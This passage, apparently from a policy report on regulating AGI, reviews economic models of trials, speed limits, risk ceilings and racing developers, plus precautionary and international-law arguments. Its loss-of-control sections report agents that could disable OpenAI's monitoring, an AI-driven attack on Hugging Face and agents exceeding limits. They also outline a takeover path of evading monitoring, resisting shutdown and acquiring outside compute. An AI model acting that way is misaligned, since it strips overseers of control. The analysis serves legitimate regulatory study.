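Waiting is the best policy if the danger becomes clear with time, but worthless otherwise. The trial is only 1 unit worse than the ideal form of waiting, and it doesn't depend on time to reveal the danger. A legislature unsure whether waiting would reveal the danger would probably prefer the trial.

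But the trial must be good at finding the danger. Let *m* be the chance that it misses a danger that is really there. Society then deploys the technology everywhere, which adds a loss of 90 and a gain of 10. Since there is a 20% chance of danger to begin with, the value of the trial falls to

7 − 20% × 80*m* = 7 − 16*m*

This is above zero only if the trial would reveal a real danger at least 56% of the time. Under Gans's assumption, a 10% trial has only a 10% chance of revealing it. Society would then do better not to expand after the trial, which would be worth nothing at best. The best plan under that assumption is to start with about 78% of users, which is worth only 0.9. This calculation assumes that users keep the technology after the loss, because withdrawing it would no longer help. When small trials reveal little and the harm is permanent, no policy is much better than not adopting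 the technology.

### Required tests before wide release

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study who should decide whether a developer releases an AI system to everybody at once or first to a limited group, which they call beta testing. A larger group makes the test more likely to produce information, up to a size at which it is certain to. Some uncertainty remains even then, because certain effects appear only in the long run. A regulator might therefore withdraw a system even if its test results looked fairly mild.

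In the model, developers are more optimistic than society, and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. This makes liability a weaker deterrent even for a developer that can pay. Suppose a release would earn $10 million and has, in society's view, a 20% chance of causing $100 million of harm. A developer liable for the harm should expect to pay $20 million in damages. But if it believes the chance is 5%, it expects to pay only $5 million and releases the system.

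The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. This works better, but an optimistic developer also expects better results from the test than society does, so it tests on too many people. The regulator would have to know the developer's beliefs to correct for this. If it asked, the developer could pretend to be more worried than it was and pay less tax.

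Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The regulator permits full release if uncertainty is low. If it is high, the regulator limits the number of users in a first test, then either approves wide release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because it sets the limits itself. In their model, the rule also works when the developer could not pay for all the harm the system causes.

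An earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and recommended combining testing with liability. The later change in recommendation is a reason to be cautious about any one model's ranking of policies. The argument about optimistic developers is still persuasive, since a company whose staff feared the worst would be less likely to build the system. But the model assumes that the regulator's beliefs are the right standard, and an official who is too pessimistic would withdraw useful systems.

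Regulators already run similar schemes. The British financial regulator introduced one in 2015, and more than 50 others have followed. For AI, Guerreiro and colleagues point to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. This example shows that a developer will sometimes limit a release to learn about its risks. But Anthropic chose the limits itself, and the two-stage rule is mainly meant to take that choice away from the developer.

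They conclude that the regulator should simply permit or forbid an irreversible release, which is too strong as general advice. They represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so learning has no value. In the two-period example, the loss was permanent for the trial's users, yet a reliable trial was still worth 7 because it protected everybody else. Their conclusion makes more sense for published weights, because a developer cannot publish weights to only a tenth of the world, though it can first let a limited group use the model on its own servers.

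### How people could learn about AGI

Whether to legislate early or wait depends on the danger. Many social effects appear only through use. Gans gives the example of schools, where AI makes it harder to assess students and may discourage them from working, but could eventually provide personal tuition. A laboratory test can measure how well a model writes essays, but not how teachers and students will adapt over five years. If schools can later drop the tool, early use is a sensible way to learn.

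Testing is a better way to learn about a model's dangerous skills than observing how people use it. Evaluators can check whether a model can find flaws in software before criminals can use the model. The tests are imperfect, as Anthropic's ambiguous results on biological weapons showed, but learning through use would mean waiting for an attack.

Loss of control is the hardest case. In both Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Gans's, the absence of harm is evidence of safety. This inference fails if a system becomes dangerous only once it is capable enough, or if it behaves well until it has a chance to take control. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 20 years without harm reduce the probability of harm from 20% to about 8%. But if models were too weak to cause the disaster for the first 15 of those years, only the last five count as evidence, and the probability falls only to about 16%. A legislature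 that counted all 20 years as evidence of safety would be relaxing its rules soon after models became capable of causing the disaster.

Regulators learn little from a pause unless researchers use it to develop better tests, so a law that imposes one should also fund the research. A country can also learn by watching others adopt first. But every country has some reason to let another take the risk, and Gans notes that this usually leads to too little learning overall.

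The example also assumes that everybody knows the chance of danger is 20%. Nobody has such a figure for loss of control, and deciding without known probabilities requires other methods.

### When the danger exists before release

All three models address how widely society should use a technology that already exists, and they assume the technology is harmless until people adopt it. This is a poor assumption for AGI. A limit on adoption would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which came chiefly from an internal AI model, and a thief could also steal a dangerous model before its release.

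Learning in the laboratory therefore has a cost that the models leave out. In the two-period example, waiting was worth 8 if people could discover the danger without deployment. Suppose they can do so only by building the system and testing it, and let *e* be the chance that a dangerous system escapes during the tests and causes the full loss of 100. The value of waiting becomes

8 − 20% × 100*e* = 8 − 20*e*

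A 10% chance of escape reduces the value to 6, so building and testing the system is still worthwhile. With a possible loss of 10,000, the plan is worthwhile only if the chance of escape is below 0.4%. The larger the possible loss, the less a legislature can rely on rules that first apply at release.

Delaying adoption may also fail to slow development. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anybody uses it. If this were true of AGI, the first system people used after a ten-year ban on use would have had ten more years of improvement. But customers pay for much of the development, so a ban would probably slow it somewhat, although a company with patient investors or a government contract could continue. Whether the law should limit the speed of development directly is a separate question, which also depends on how rival developers would respond.

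An unreleased system is in one respect easier to control than a released one, because the developer can still delete it if nobody has stolen it and it has not escaped. This favours a version of the two-stage rule that starts inside the company. The developer would test a new model in isolation and need approval before giving it internet access or letting it help train its successor. The regulator would then have to know about internal models, but most current laws require developers to tell it little about them.

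### The cost of premature law

A law written too soon can miss systems it should cover, as the first draft of the EU's AI Act missed general-purpose models and California's SB 1047 would almost certainly have missed o1-mini. Both cases support keeping the legal test easy to change. They are weaker evidence for passing no law, since legislators learned from both attempts.

Rules can become entrenched, as technologies do. Companies hire compliance staff and design products around a legal threshold, and those that have paid for a licence may oppose opening the market to others. Early government decisions can also entrench a technology. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) describes how the choice of light-water reactors for nuclear submarines led private companies to develop the same design for civilian power stations. Heavy-water reactors fell behind, although they initially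 had lower running costs and were probably safer. A law that favoured one way of building AI on early evidence could similarly leave a better alternative undeveloped.

Gans also argues that an early ban can be worse than making companies pay for harm. In his model, people discover the harm of a technology by using it, so a ban prevents them from finding out whether it is safe. A ban also prevents improvements that might have made the technology worth having despite some harm. He finds that liability often performs better because companies take the possible harm into account without having to abandon the technology. The argument applies only to harms that a company can pay for and a court can still judge, so it doesn't cover the worst outcomes of AGI.

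Liability can discourage innovation too. Galasso and Luo (2022), whose study Gans cites, found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. This suggests that a legislature does not necessarily protect innovation by leaving matters to the courts. Because the extension was only a possibility, part of the harm may have come from uncertainty, which a clear early statute could reduce. The finding is weaker evidence that society lost, because a count of patents does not distinguish useful implants from dangerous ones. Implants also differ from frontier AI, where a few very rich companies do much of the work.

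Legal and public pressure can also redirect research. Gans cites another study by Galasso and Luo, on diagnostic radiation devices, as evidence that an industry may respond to concern about harm by developing safer technology. A safety law for AI might similarly reduce work on some products and increase work on testing and monitoring, a change that a count of total patents would not show.

Even a well-chosen precaution will usually look like a waste afterwards. In the two-period example, a law that requires the 10% trial reduces the total from 20 to 11 if the technology is safe, and reduces the loss from 80 to 9 if it is dangerous. The law is worth 7 on average, but four times out of five its only visible effect is a loss of 9. Its opponents can then point to a delay that prevented nothing, and a legislature that judges the law by that outcome alone may repeal it just before a more dangerous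 system arrives.

Collingridge preferred decisions that people could correct quickly and cheaply, and the same test applies to statutes. If a duty to report incidents proves unnecessary, a legislature can repeal it, and developers will have lost some staff time. The effects of a ban on a whole line of research are harder to undo, because the researchers may have moved to other fields or countries by the time the legislature lifts it.

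## Precaution when probabilities are unknown

Loss of control over an AGI is a case of uncertainty, which economists define as a situation where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. When people can estimate those probabilities, economists call it risk. Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes both drew this distinction in 1921, and Sunstein (2024) applies it to regulation in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*.

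Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that uncertainty is a separate category from risk, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they act on. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers. An observer could infer probabilities from those choices, but the dogs would still not know how likely an accident was.

Treating every outcome as equally likely does not help either. A legislator who lists two outcomes, extinction and survival, would put the chance of extinction at one half. Splitting survival into two outcomes, with and without a disaster, would lower that chance to one third without any new evidence.

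Complete uncertainty is rare, however. Experts can often give a range, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty, and a range may be enough. Take a precaution that costs $2 billion and removes a tenth of the chance, *p*, of a $10 trillion catastrophe. It is worth taking when

*p* × 10% × $10 trillion > $2 billion

which is true if *p* is above 0.2%. A legislator who knows only that *p* is between 1% and 5% can go ahead, but one who knows only that it is between 0.01% and 5% cannot tell. The effect of the precaution may be just as uncertain. If it removed only a thousandth of the danger, *p* would have to be above 20%.

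### Weak and strong precaution

Under the weak precautionary principle, lack of proof of harm is no reason for inaction. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration has a version of it: when serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under the strong principle, no activity may proceed until someone has shown that it is safe. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature comes close to this, stating that activities should not proceed when their potential harms are not fully understood.

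*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) also sets out four versions in between, which the law professor Richard Stewart distinguished. The AI examples in the table are invented.

| Version | Rule | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Nonpreclusion** | Uncertainty does not rule out regulation | A legislature may require safety frameworks before anybody has proved that models can escape control |
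| **Margin of safety** | Keep the activity below the level at which harm appears | If agents start to evade monitoring after ten hours alone, nobody may leave them alone for more than five |
| **Best available technology** | Use the best safeguards unless the activity poses no appreciable risk | Developers must protect model weights with the strongest security on the market |
| **Prohibitory** | Stop the activity unless it poses no appreciable risk | Nobody may train a frontier model without first showing that it will be safe |

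Sunstein considers the weak principle a truism, but a useful one, because people sometimes demand certainty before acting. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem.

### The argument for acting before proof

A supporter of early regulation can use the weak principle as follows:

1. AGI could cause catastrophic and irreversible harm.
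2. The threat is more than speculation.
3. Precautions would cost less than the harm.
4. Under these conditions, lack of proof is no reason to wait.
5. So governments should regulate now.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, and Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, broadly accept all of this. The possible severity of the harm is the least disputed part. Even the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots*, which argues that regulators should show that a problem exists before acting, acknowledges that existential risks deserve careful evaluation because their impact could be so high.

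There is much more disagreement about whether the threat goes beyond speculation. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the threat nonsense and compares it to predictions of famine in the 1960s. But a failed prediction about food is weak evidence about AI, and other warnings have been right. Sunstein cites a collection of cases, including asbestos, in which governments responded too slowly to real dangers.

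The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late, but argue that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about an alien invasion, which would also be catastrophic.

The claim about cost has a logical gap. A $1 billion precaution against a $1 trillion disaster costs far less than the harm, but if the disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, the precaution prevents at most $1 million of expected harm. Comparing the cost with the expected harm prevented requires the unknown probability, so the argument is incomplete without a way to choose that doesn't depend on it.

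### Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle

Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle cannot fill this gap, because it forbids both action and inaction. Suppose a government bans a model because nobody has shown that it is safe. Nobody has shown that the ban is safe either, since patients may die for lack of a medicine that the model would have helped to discover. People find the principle workable only because they ignore some of the risks. Sunstein attributes this partly to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain.

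Sunstein proposes a narrower rule, the anti-catastrophe principle, for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. Regulators may then do best to follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which one option brings either $100 or a bullet and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew nothing about the probabilities would be sensible to choose the second.

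Maximin makes sense only in special circumstances. The philosopher John Rawls described three conditions that favour it: people cannot estimate the probabilities, they care little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and the other options could have outcomes they would find hard to accept. Gardiner adds that the danger must be realistic.

Some AGI precautions meet the condition that people care little about the gains they give up, and others do not. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so a ban on frontier models does not meet the condition. A duty to protect model weights or report escaped agents does, because it gives up very little. Tokson uses maximin to argue for regulating AI now rather than waiting. His argument is convincing for basic safety requirements like those in SB 1047, which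 he calls a small step, but much less convincing for a ban.

The cost of a precaution against AI matters even if no gain could make up for extinction, because AI is not the only possible catastrophe. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards of unknown probability. If eliminating each one cost 1% of national income, eliminating 20 would take a fifth of it and eliminating 1,000 would be impossible. The society would have to choose which hazards to eliminate, and it could hardly do that without some idea of which were more likely.

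Irreversible harm may call for a separate principle. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) suggests that regulators who know little about such a harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. For AI, this could mean training inspectors and requiring developers to keep a working way to shut their models down. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) also gives a political reason for precaution: officials may delay without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits much later.

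### A duty under international law

These principles concern what governments should do. Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges them to regulate AI's existential risk. Their derivation has five steps:

1. Precaution began in environmental law but is now a general principle of international law, which also covers health and dangerous technologies.
2. The alarm among AI experts is enough to meet the principle's test of serious or irreversible damage.
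3. The right to life requires states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create.
4. Combined with precaution, this duty extends to grave threats that are still uncertain.
5. So states must regulate the development of AI.

The anti-catastrophe principle can be used to answer critics who want to weigh the benefits of AI against a speculative harm. Sunstein does not insist on ordinary cost-benefit analysis for catastrophes of unknown probability, and asks only that regulators choose the least costly way to achieve their aim.

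The derivation is strongest on the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has said that a state can violate this right even if nobody dies. In a 2022 case against Australia, it considered threats from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to license and supervise dangerous activities. A government therefore could not defend itself merely by saying that AGI does not exist yet.

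The other steps are weaker. The article's own notes cite a 2006 World Trade Organization (WTO) panel, which found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle, and a scholar who confines it to the environment. The Human Rights Committee explicitly endorsed precaution when discussing environmental damage and climate change. The European cases involved dangers such as a waste site and a reservoir, which people understood far better than they understand AGI. If the duty covers only "reasonably foreseeable" threats, a court would have to decide whether loss of control is more than speculation.

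Sunstein's principle is advice about how to regulate, so it can help show that a precaution is sensible, but it cannot supply the missing legal step of showing that a treaty requires it. His 2024 essay also makes the case for precaution depend on how much society loses by avoiding the worst case, so it gives only limited support to a duty that would apply regardless of that loss.

Even if the duty exists, states have considerable freedom in how they meet it, and Druzin and colleagues do not say which rules would be enough. The United States might argue that SB 53 and similar laws already satisfy it. Enforcement would also be difficult, because the United States ratified the Covenant with a declaration that people cannot rely on its main articles directly in American courts.

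The derivation better supports a more modest conclusion, that international law permits precaution. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that restricted imports of AI products could cite that ruling to defend itself against a trade complaint.

### McGinnis's case against regulation

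The legal scholar John McGinnis rejects precautionary regulation in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022). He argues that regulators cannot tell which lines of research create an existential threat, partly because the threat is neither imminent nor probable, so they would hold back useful work. National rules might also let rogue nations get ahead and threaten democracies. A treaty would not solve this, because it is difficult or impossible to verify that another country has stopped prohibited research. McGinnis would instead subsidise the development of AI that poses no existential threat, and people would also learn about the dangers from this work.

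The difficulty of identifying dangerous research is a strong objection to a law that bans particular lines of research, but a weaker one to a law that requires every large developer to test its models, secure the weights and report incidents. Officials can enforce much of the second kind of law without predicting which research will lead to AGI.

The danger from a less careful rival also depends on the rule. A two-year pause could give a rival time to catch up, while a $10 million test would hardly slow a company that spends billions. Better security could even slow the rival by making models harder to steal. But if a ban could end with a reckless government controlling AGI, and going without one could end with nobody controlling it, both options have a terrible worst case, and maximin alone may not be enough to choose between them.

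Druzin and colleagues partly agree with McGinnis about verification. They expect AI to be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because it is code that anyone with enough computing power can run. But they conclude that countries need shared rules to escape the arms race, while McGinnis thinks such rules cannot work. Verification would be easier for large training runs than for research in general, because large runs need huge data centres that inspectors can look for. That advantage would shrink if dangerous models became cheap to train.

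Subsidies are a good idea, but an official who funds only AI that is not an existential threat still has to tell safe research from dangerous research, which McGinnis says regulators cannot do. Funding better safety tests would avoid this problem, and a government can do that while also regulating AI.

The argument for precaution may also be too broad, because similar reasoning would support banning many other technologies. Gardiner thought maximin suited genetically modified crops, and the political theorist Jon Elster applied it to nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. Strict regulation of the crops might have deprived very poor people of cheap food.

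Supporters of precaution can reply that it should apply only to realistic dangers, which would exclude alien invasions. But Sunstein points out that dismissing a danger as unrealistic is already a judgment about its probability, so they still need at least a rough idea of likelihood. A better reply is that precaution usually means something milder than a ban. For example, a new medicine could kill people, so governments require tests, but few people think they should ban medicines altogether.

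### What expert forecasts tell a legislator

Forecasts about AI differ widely. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Tokson cites a survey in which a majority of experts put the chance of human extinction, or something equivalent, at 10% or more. On timing, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2023 that AGI might be a few years away, perhaps within a decade. A paper from the same year put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. These forecasts all predate the attack on Hugging Face, so opinions may have changed.

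Legislators can learn from such figures that many specialists take the danger seriously, but not whether the true probability is closer to 10% or 0.1%, because surveys only collect opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such forecasts should not inform policy at all.

Tokson replies that experts can break the question into parts and find a precedent for each. They can use past progress in AI to judge the chance of building a superhuman system, and existing systems that have misbehaved to judge the chance that it will pursue the wrong goals. To judge the chance that such a system would wipe out humanity, he suggests looking at species that humans have driven extinct. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an overall estimate.

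This makes the disagreement clearer but does not necessarily reduce it. An optimist might choose 20%, 10% and 5%, which multiply to 0.1%. A pessimist might choose 90%, 50% and 40%, which multiply to 18%, or 180 times as much. The precedents are also only loosely comparable, because no other species designed the humans who drove it extinct or tested them beforehand.

Expert disagreement is a much better argument against expensive precautions than against cheap ones. In the earlier example, the $2 billion precaution was worth taking if the chance of catastrophe was above 0.2%, so the pessimist would support it and the optimist would not. If it cost $100 million, the threshold would fall to 0.01% and both would support it.

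Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson answers that this would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Disagreement can even be a reason to act. A legislator who gave the optimist's figure a weight of 90% and the pessimist's 10% would arrive at

90% × 0.1% + 10% × 18% ≈ 1.9%

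which is still far above the threshold for the $2 billion precaution. But this method gives great influence to anyone who names a high enough number, so the legislator has to decide whose forecasts deserve any weight.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a forum post by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities let others see who predicts AI progress accurately. This works for questions whose answers people can later check, such as when an agent will first copy itself to an outside server. Nobody could score a forecast of extinction after extinction happened, and a good record on short-term questions may not carry over to forecasts of extinction.

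### Evidence that would make the threat more than speculative

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* asks what would have to happen for extinction by a rogue AI to become a realistic threat. One way to answer is to list the steps that loss of control would probably involve and look for evidence of each:

- A system works on its own for long periods.
- It does things that its developer did not intend and would have forbidden.
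- It evades monitoring or resists being shut down.
- It obtains money or computing power that its developer does not control.
- People try to stop it and fail.

By December 2026 there was evidence for the first three, including the attack on Hugging Face and the internal agents that could disable OpenAI's monitoring. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants proof that a problem is systemic rather than anecdotal. California's Attorney General counted 80 known incidents, which suggests a pattern of agents exceeding their limits, although many of the incidents may have been minor. None of this shows that people would be unable to stop a more capable system.

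Controlled tests could provide evidence about the remaining steps. Researchers could give successive models the same opportunity to acquire outside computing power and record how often each one took it. They could then measure how long a trained team needed to regain control. If more capable models acquired outside computing power more often and took longer to stop, the threat would be well beyond speculation, even if nobody could estimate the probability of extinction. The opposite trend would be reassuring, but less so if the models could tell that they were being tested.

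Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends spending most effort on more urgent risks, but says protective measures will become necessary as AI approaches general intelligence. To follow this advice, a government needs to know how close developers are to that point. Much of that information is in the developers' test results and incident records, so even a legislature that wants to wait for better evidence has a reason to require developers to share it.

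## Rules that change with the evidence

A legislature can also pass a law before AGI exists and let later facts decide how strict it becomes. Such adaptive laws take four main forms:

| Form | How the law changes | Who decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegated updating** | An agency revises a threshold or standard | The agency, within limits in the statute | Industry captures the agency, or the agency can't keep up |
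| **Conditional duty** | A duty starts when a model shows a specified capability | The legislature picks the capability, and testers decide whether a model has it | Nobody looks, the result is ambiguous, or the finding comes too late |
| **Expiry clause** | The law lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it | A later legislature | Deadlock kills a law that most members still want |
| **Cap on pace** | A limit on the technology's scale rises as evidence arrives | A regulator | Developers hide their growth, or rivals outside the law overtake them |

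A legislature may let an agency update a law in only one direction. The FRONTIER Act would allow an official to raise its coverage thresholds but never to lower them, so the official could respond to new evidence only by shrinking the group of regulated developers.

A duty that applies only once a danger appears places little burden on developers until then, which should make it easier to pass. For example, a statute could require approval for larger training runs once any model has copied itself to an outside server. Like any rule triggered by a model's capabilities, this one would need compulsory tests, and they would have to be much quicker than Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological weapons.

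When a law has an expiry clause, its supporters must win another vote to keep it. If a divided legislature has a 50% chance of passing any AI bill in a given term, a law that needs renewal every term has a one-in-eight chance of surviving three renewals. A required review, like California's yearly one, leaves the law in force while legislators argue. Expiry has the opposite effect on federal preemption. The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked certain state laws for three years, and if Congress had then deadlocked, the states would have regained their power.

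### A speed limit in words and symbols

Caps on pace have the most developed theory. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models how people learn about a technology both by doing (scaling it up) and by waiting (letting time pass at the same scale). The models of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Gans each focus on one of these.

Let *x*ₜ be the technology's level in period *t*, such as the number of users or the size of the largest model, and let *M*ₜ be the regulator's cap. The developer pays a charge *φ*ₜ, where

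*φ*ₜ = 0 if *x*ₜ ≤ *M*ₜ, and *φ*ₜ = ∞ if *x*ₜ > *M*ₜ

The infinite charge above the cap works as a ban. Below the cap, the developer pays nothing and chooses its own speed. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale the technology if it ran the company itself with only the information it has. It raises the cap after good news. After bad news it leaves the cap unchanged rather than lowering it, because in the model nobody can reverse the technology.

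The developer knows at least as much as the regulator but is keener on risk. It may capture more of the gains than society does, or bear less of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this situation:

1. The speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result in the worst case, whatever the developer's private information and however keen on risk it is.
2. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that is also time-consistent. At no later point could the regulator switch to another policy that would do at least as well in every case and better in some.

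The second theorem matters because a legislature can always change the law. If developers expect the regulator to abandon its policy, they may speed up or hold back to influence the policy that replaces it. Under the speed limit, the regulator has no such reason to abandon its policy.

The earlier two-period example, with a gain of 10 a period and a 20% chance of a one-time loss of 100, shows why the developer must be free to go slower. Suppose only a trial on at least a tenth of users can reveal the danger. The best cap is then 10% of users in the first period and 100% in the second if the trial goes well. A developer that bears a fifth of the loss would expect to gain 16 from full release and only 8.6 from the trial, so without the cap it would release to everyone at once.

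Suppose the developer's engineers privately discover evidence that makes the danger 99% likely. The developer would lose 0.88 on average by running the trial, so it holds back, and society avoids an expected loss of 8.8 without the regulator needing to know about the evidence. If the regulator had ordered the developer to run the trial on schedule, society would have borne that loss. The first theorem generalises this result to any developer that is more willing than society to take risks. If such a developer chooses to go slower than the cap allows, society is at least as well off as it would have been at the cap.

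This reasoning fails for a developer that is too cautious. If it captures 10% of the gains and bears 20% of the harm, it may hold back a technology that society should want, and a cap can't make it go faster. Developers of many useful products may be in this position, since outsiders often share in the benefits.

The theorems also assume that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and stop a developer that exceeds the cap. Training compute, users and inference may all grow at different rates, which would make scale hard to measure. The assumption of irreversibility fits published weights well, but a regulator that could order a developer to withdraw a model from its own servers might safely set a higher cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

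Their 2024 model, *Robust Technology Regulation*, included learning by doing but no learning from the passage of time alone, so it concerned how far a developer should scale a technology. In the new model, keeping the level low now preserves the option of stopping later if bad news arrives, so the regulator needs a cap for each period.

The 2026 model can also account for the time people need to make a technology safer by letting a dangerous technology become safe at some rate. The speed limit remains the best policy in this version, but the regulator has to know how quickly safety work succeeds.

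### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, proposed that governments cap the existential risk each frontier company poses, for example at 1% a month, with outside assessors estimating the risk. The following month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slower capability gains could give safety work an extra year or two. Both wanted to slow development without losing the lead to a rival.

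In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a limit on delay. The answer depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The danger at any moment is

hazard = (*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*)

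where *h* is the monthly danger from having the current model, *k* the danger of each step to a stronger one, *v* the speed of progress and *S* the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. Slower progress adds months of exposure to *h*, so it helps only if safety research uses the time well.

Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project's worked example. At full speed, going from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the leader halted, a rival would need about a year to catch up, so the deadline allows 12 months of delay. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the industry, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.

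Without any safety knowledge, the final model's own hazard would be 2.82 a month. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1.) To bring it down to the ceiling, the laboratory needs

ln(2.82 / 0.0492) ≈ 4.05

units of safety knowledge. Even if all its computing power went to safety, it would gain at most 0.236 a month at the productivity that fits the example, so it would need 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months in total, so no plan can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the example (17.2 / 30).

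A plan that does work is to learn first and then develop:

1. For a year, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research.
2. It then follows its original 18-month development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety.

This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the example. Between 57% and 69%, it is not known whether the plan keeps them. At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service and get no service for the first 30 months, a delay few companies could afford. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the level in the example, customers could lose as little as 4.1%.

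Delaying a pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge becomes less useful for later models. Gan compares 12-month pauses that move capability research into safety. In the basic example, it is best to start immediately. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge loses its value, it is best to start after 9.2 months. A pause starting then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate one.

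But a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the ceiling. With a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 qualify in this second case. At the original ceiling, no pause of this type qualifies, because too little computing power goes to safety once development resumes.

Staying within the ceiling does not guarantee a low total risk. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The simulated plans do much better only because their hazard is usually far below the ceiling. A limit on total risk over the whole period would control the chance of catastrophe more directly.

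All these figures follow from one group's judgments. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though lowering the 75% figure and the ceiling by the same proportion would not change the 57% and 69% thresholds. The model also assumes that the laboratory obeys and that somebody can measure the hazard. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all the output. Independent checks would be useful, since Anthropic has a stake in the debate.

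### When rivals have to stop together

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use these remarks to introduce a model of two firms that each develop a technology at a constant speed until they decide to stop for good.

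A firm's profit rises as its own technology advances and falls as its rival's does. The chance of a disaster, which would end both firms' profits, depends on how advanced the leading technology is. If another month of development raises a firm's profits by 3% and brings a 2% chance of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the chance of disaster is 4%, the firm would rather stop, as long as its rival also stops soon enough.

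If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. Competition still takes both firms further than a firm with no serious rival would go. In one example, such a firm would stop after about 1.9 units of time, while two rivals could continue until about 3.5, when the hazard is nearly twice as high.

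The result changes if news travels slowly. Let *r* be the rate at which firms discount future profits, *α* the growth in profit from a firm's own progress, *β* the loss from its rival's progress and *λ* the hazard. In the simplest case, an endless race is possible when the rate at which firms detect a stop is below

*rα* / (*λ* − *α* + *β*)

With values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.25 and 1, the threshold is 1/15. If the two firms take more than 15 units of time on average to notice that a rival has stopped, both may carry on until the disaster happens, though they could also both stop.

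Distrust is a worse problem. If each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. Faster news can hurt at first, because each firm is then tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. In one example, a firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. With an average news delay of three units, the two firms could still stop together. Cutting the delay to one unit removes that possibility, but cutting it to half a unit makes stopping first worthwhile.

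The model fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that firms cannot slow down, or resume after stopping, and that the danger ends once both stop developing. But existing AI systems can still cause harm during a pause. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if such danger persists, firms stop only when risk is growing fast enough, so a high but steady risk would not stop the race. If firms can resume, the threat of resuming might sustain either a longer race or an earlier stop.

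### Why a common rule slows the race

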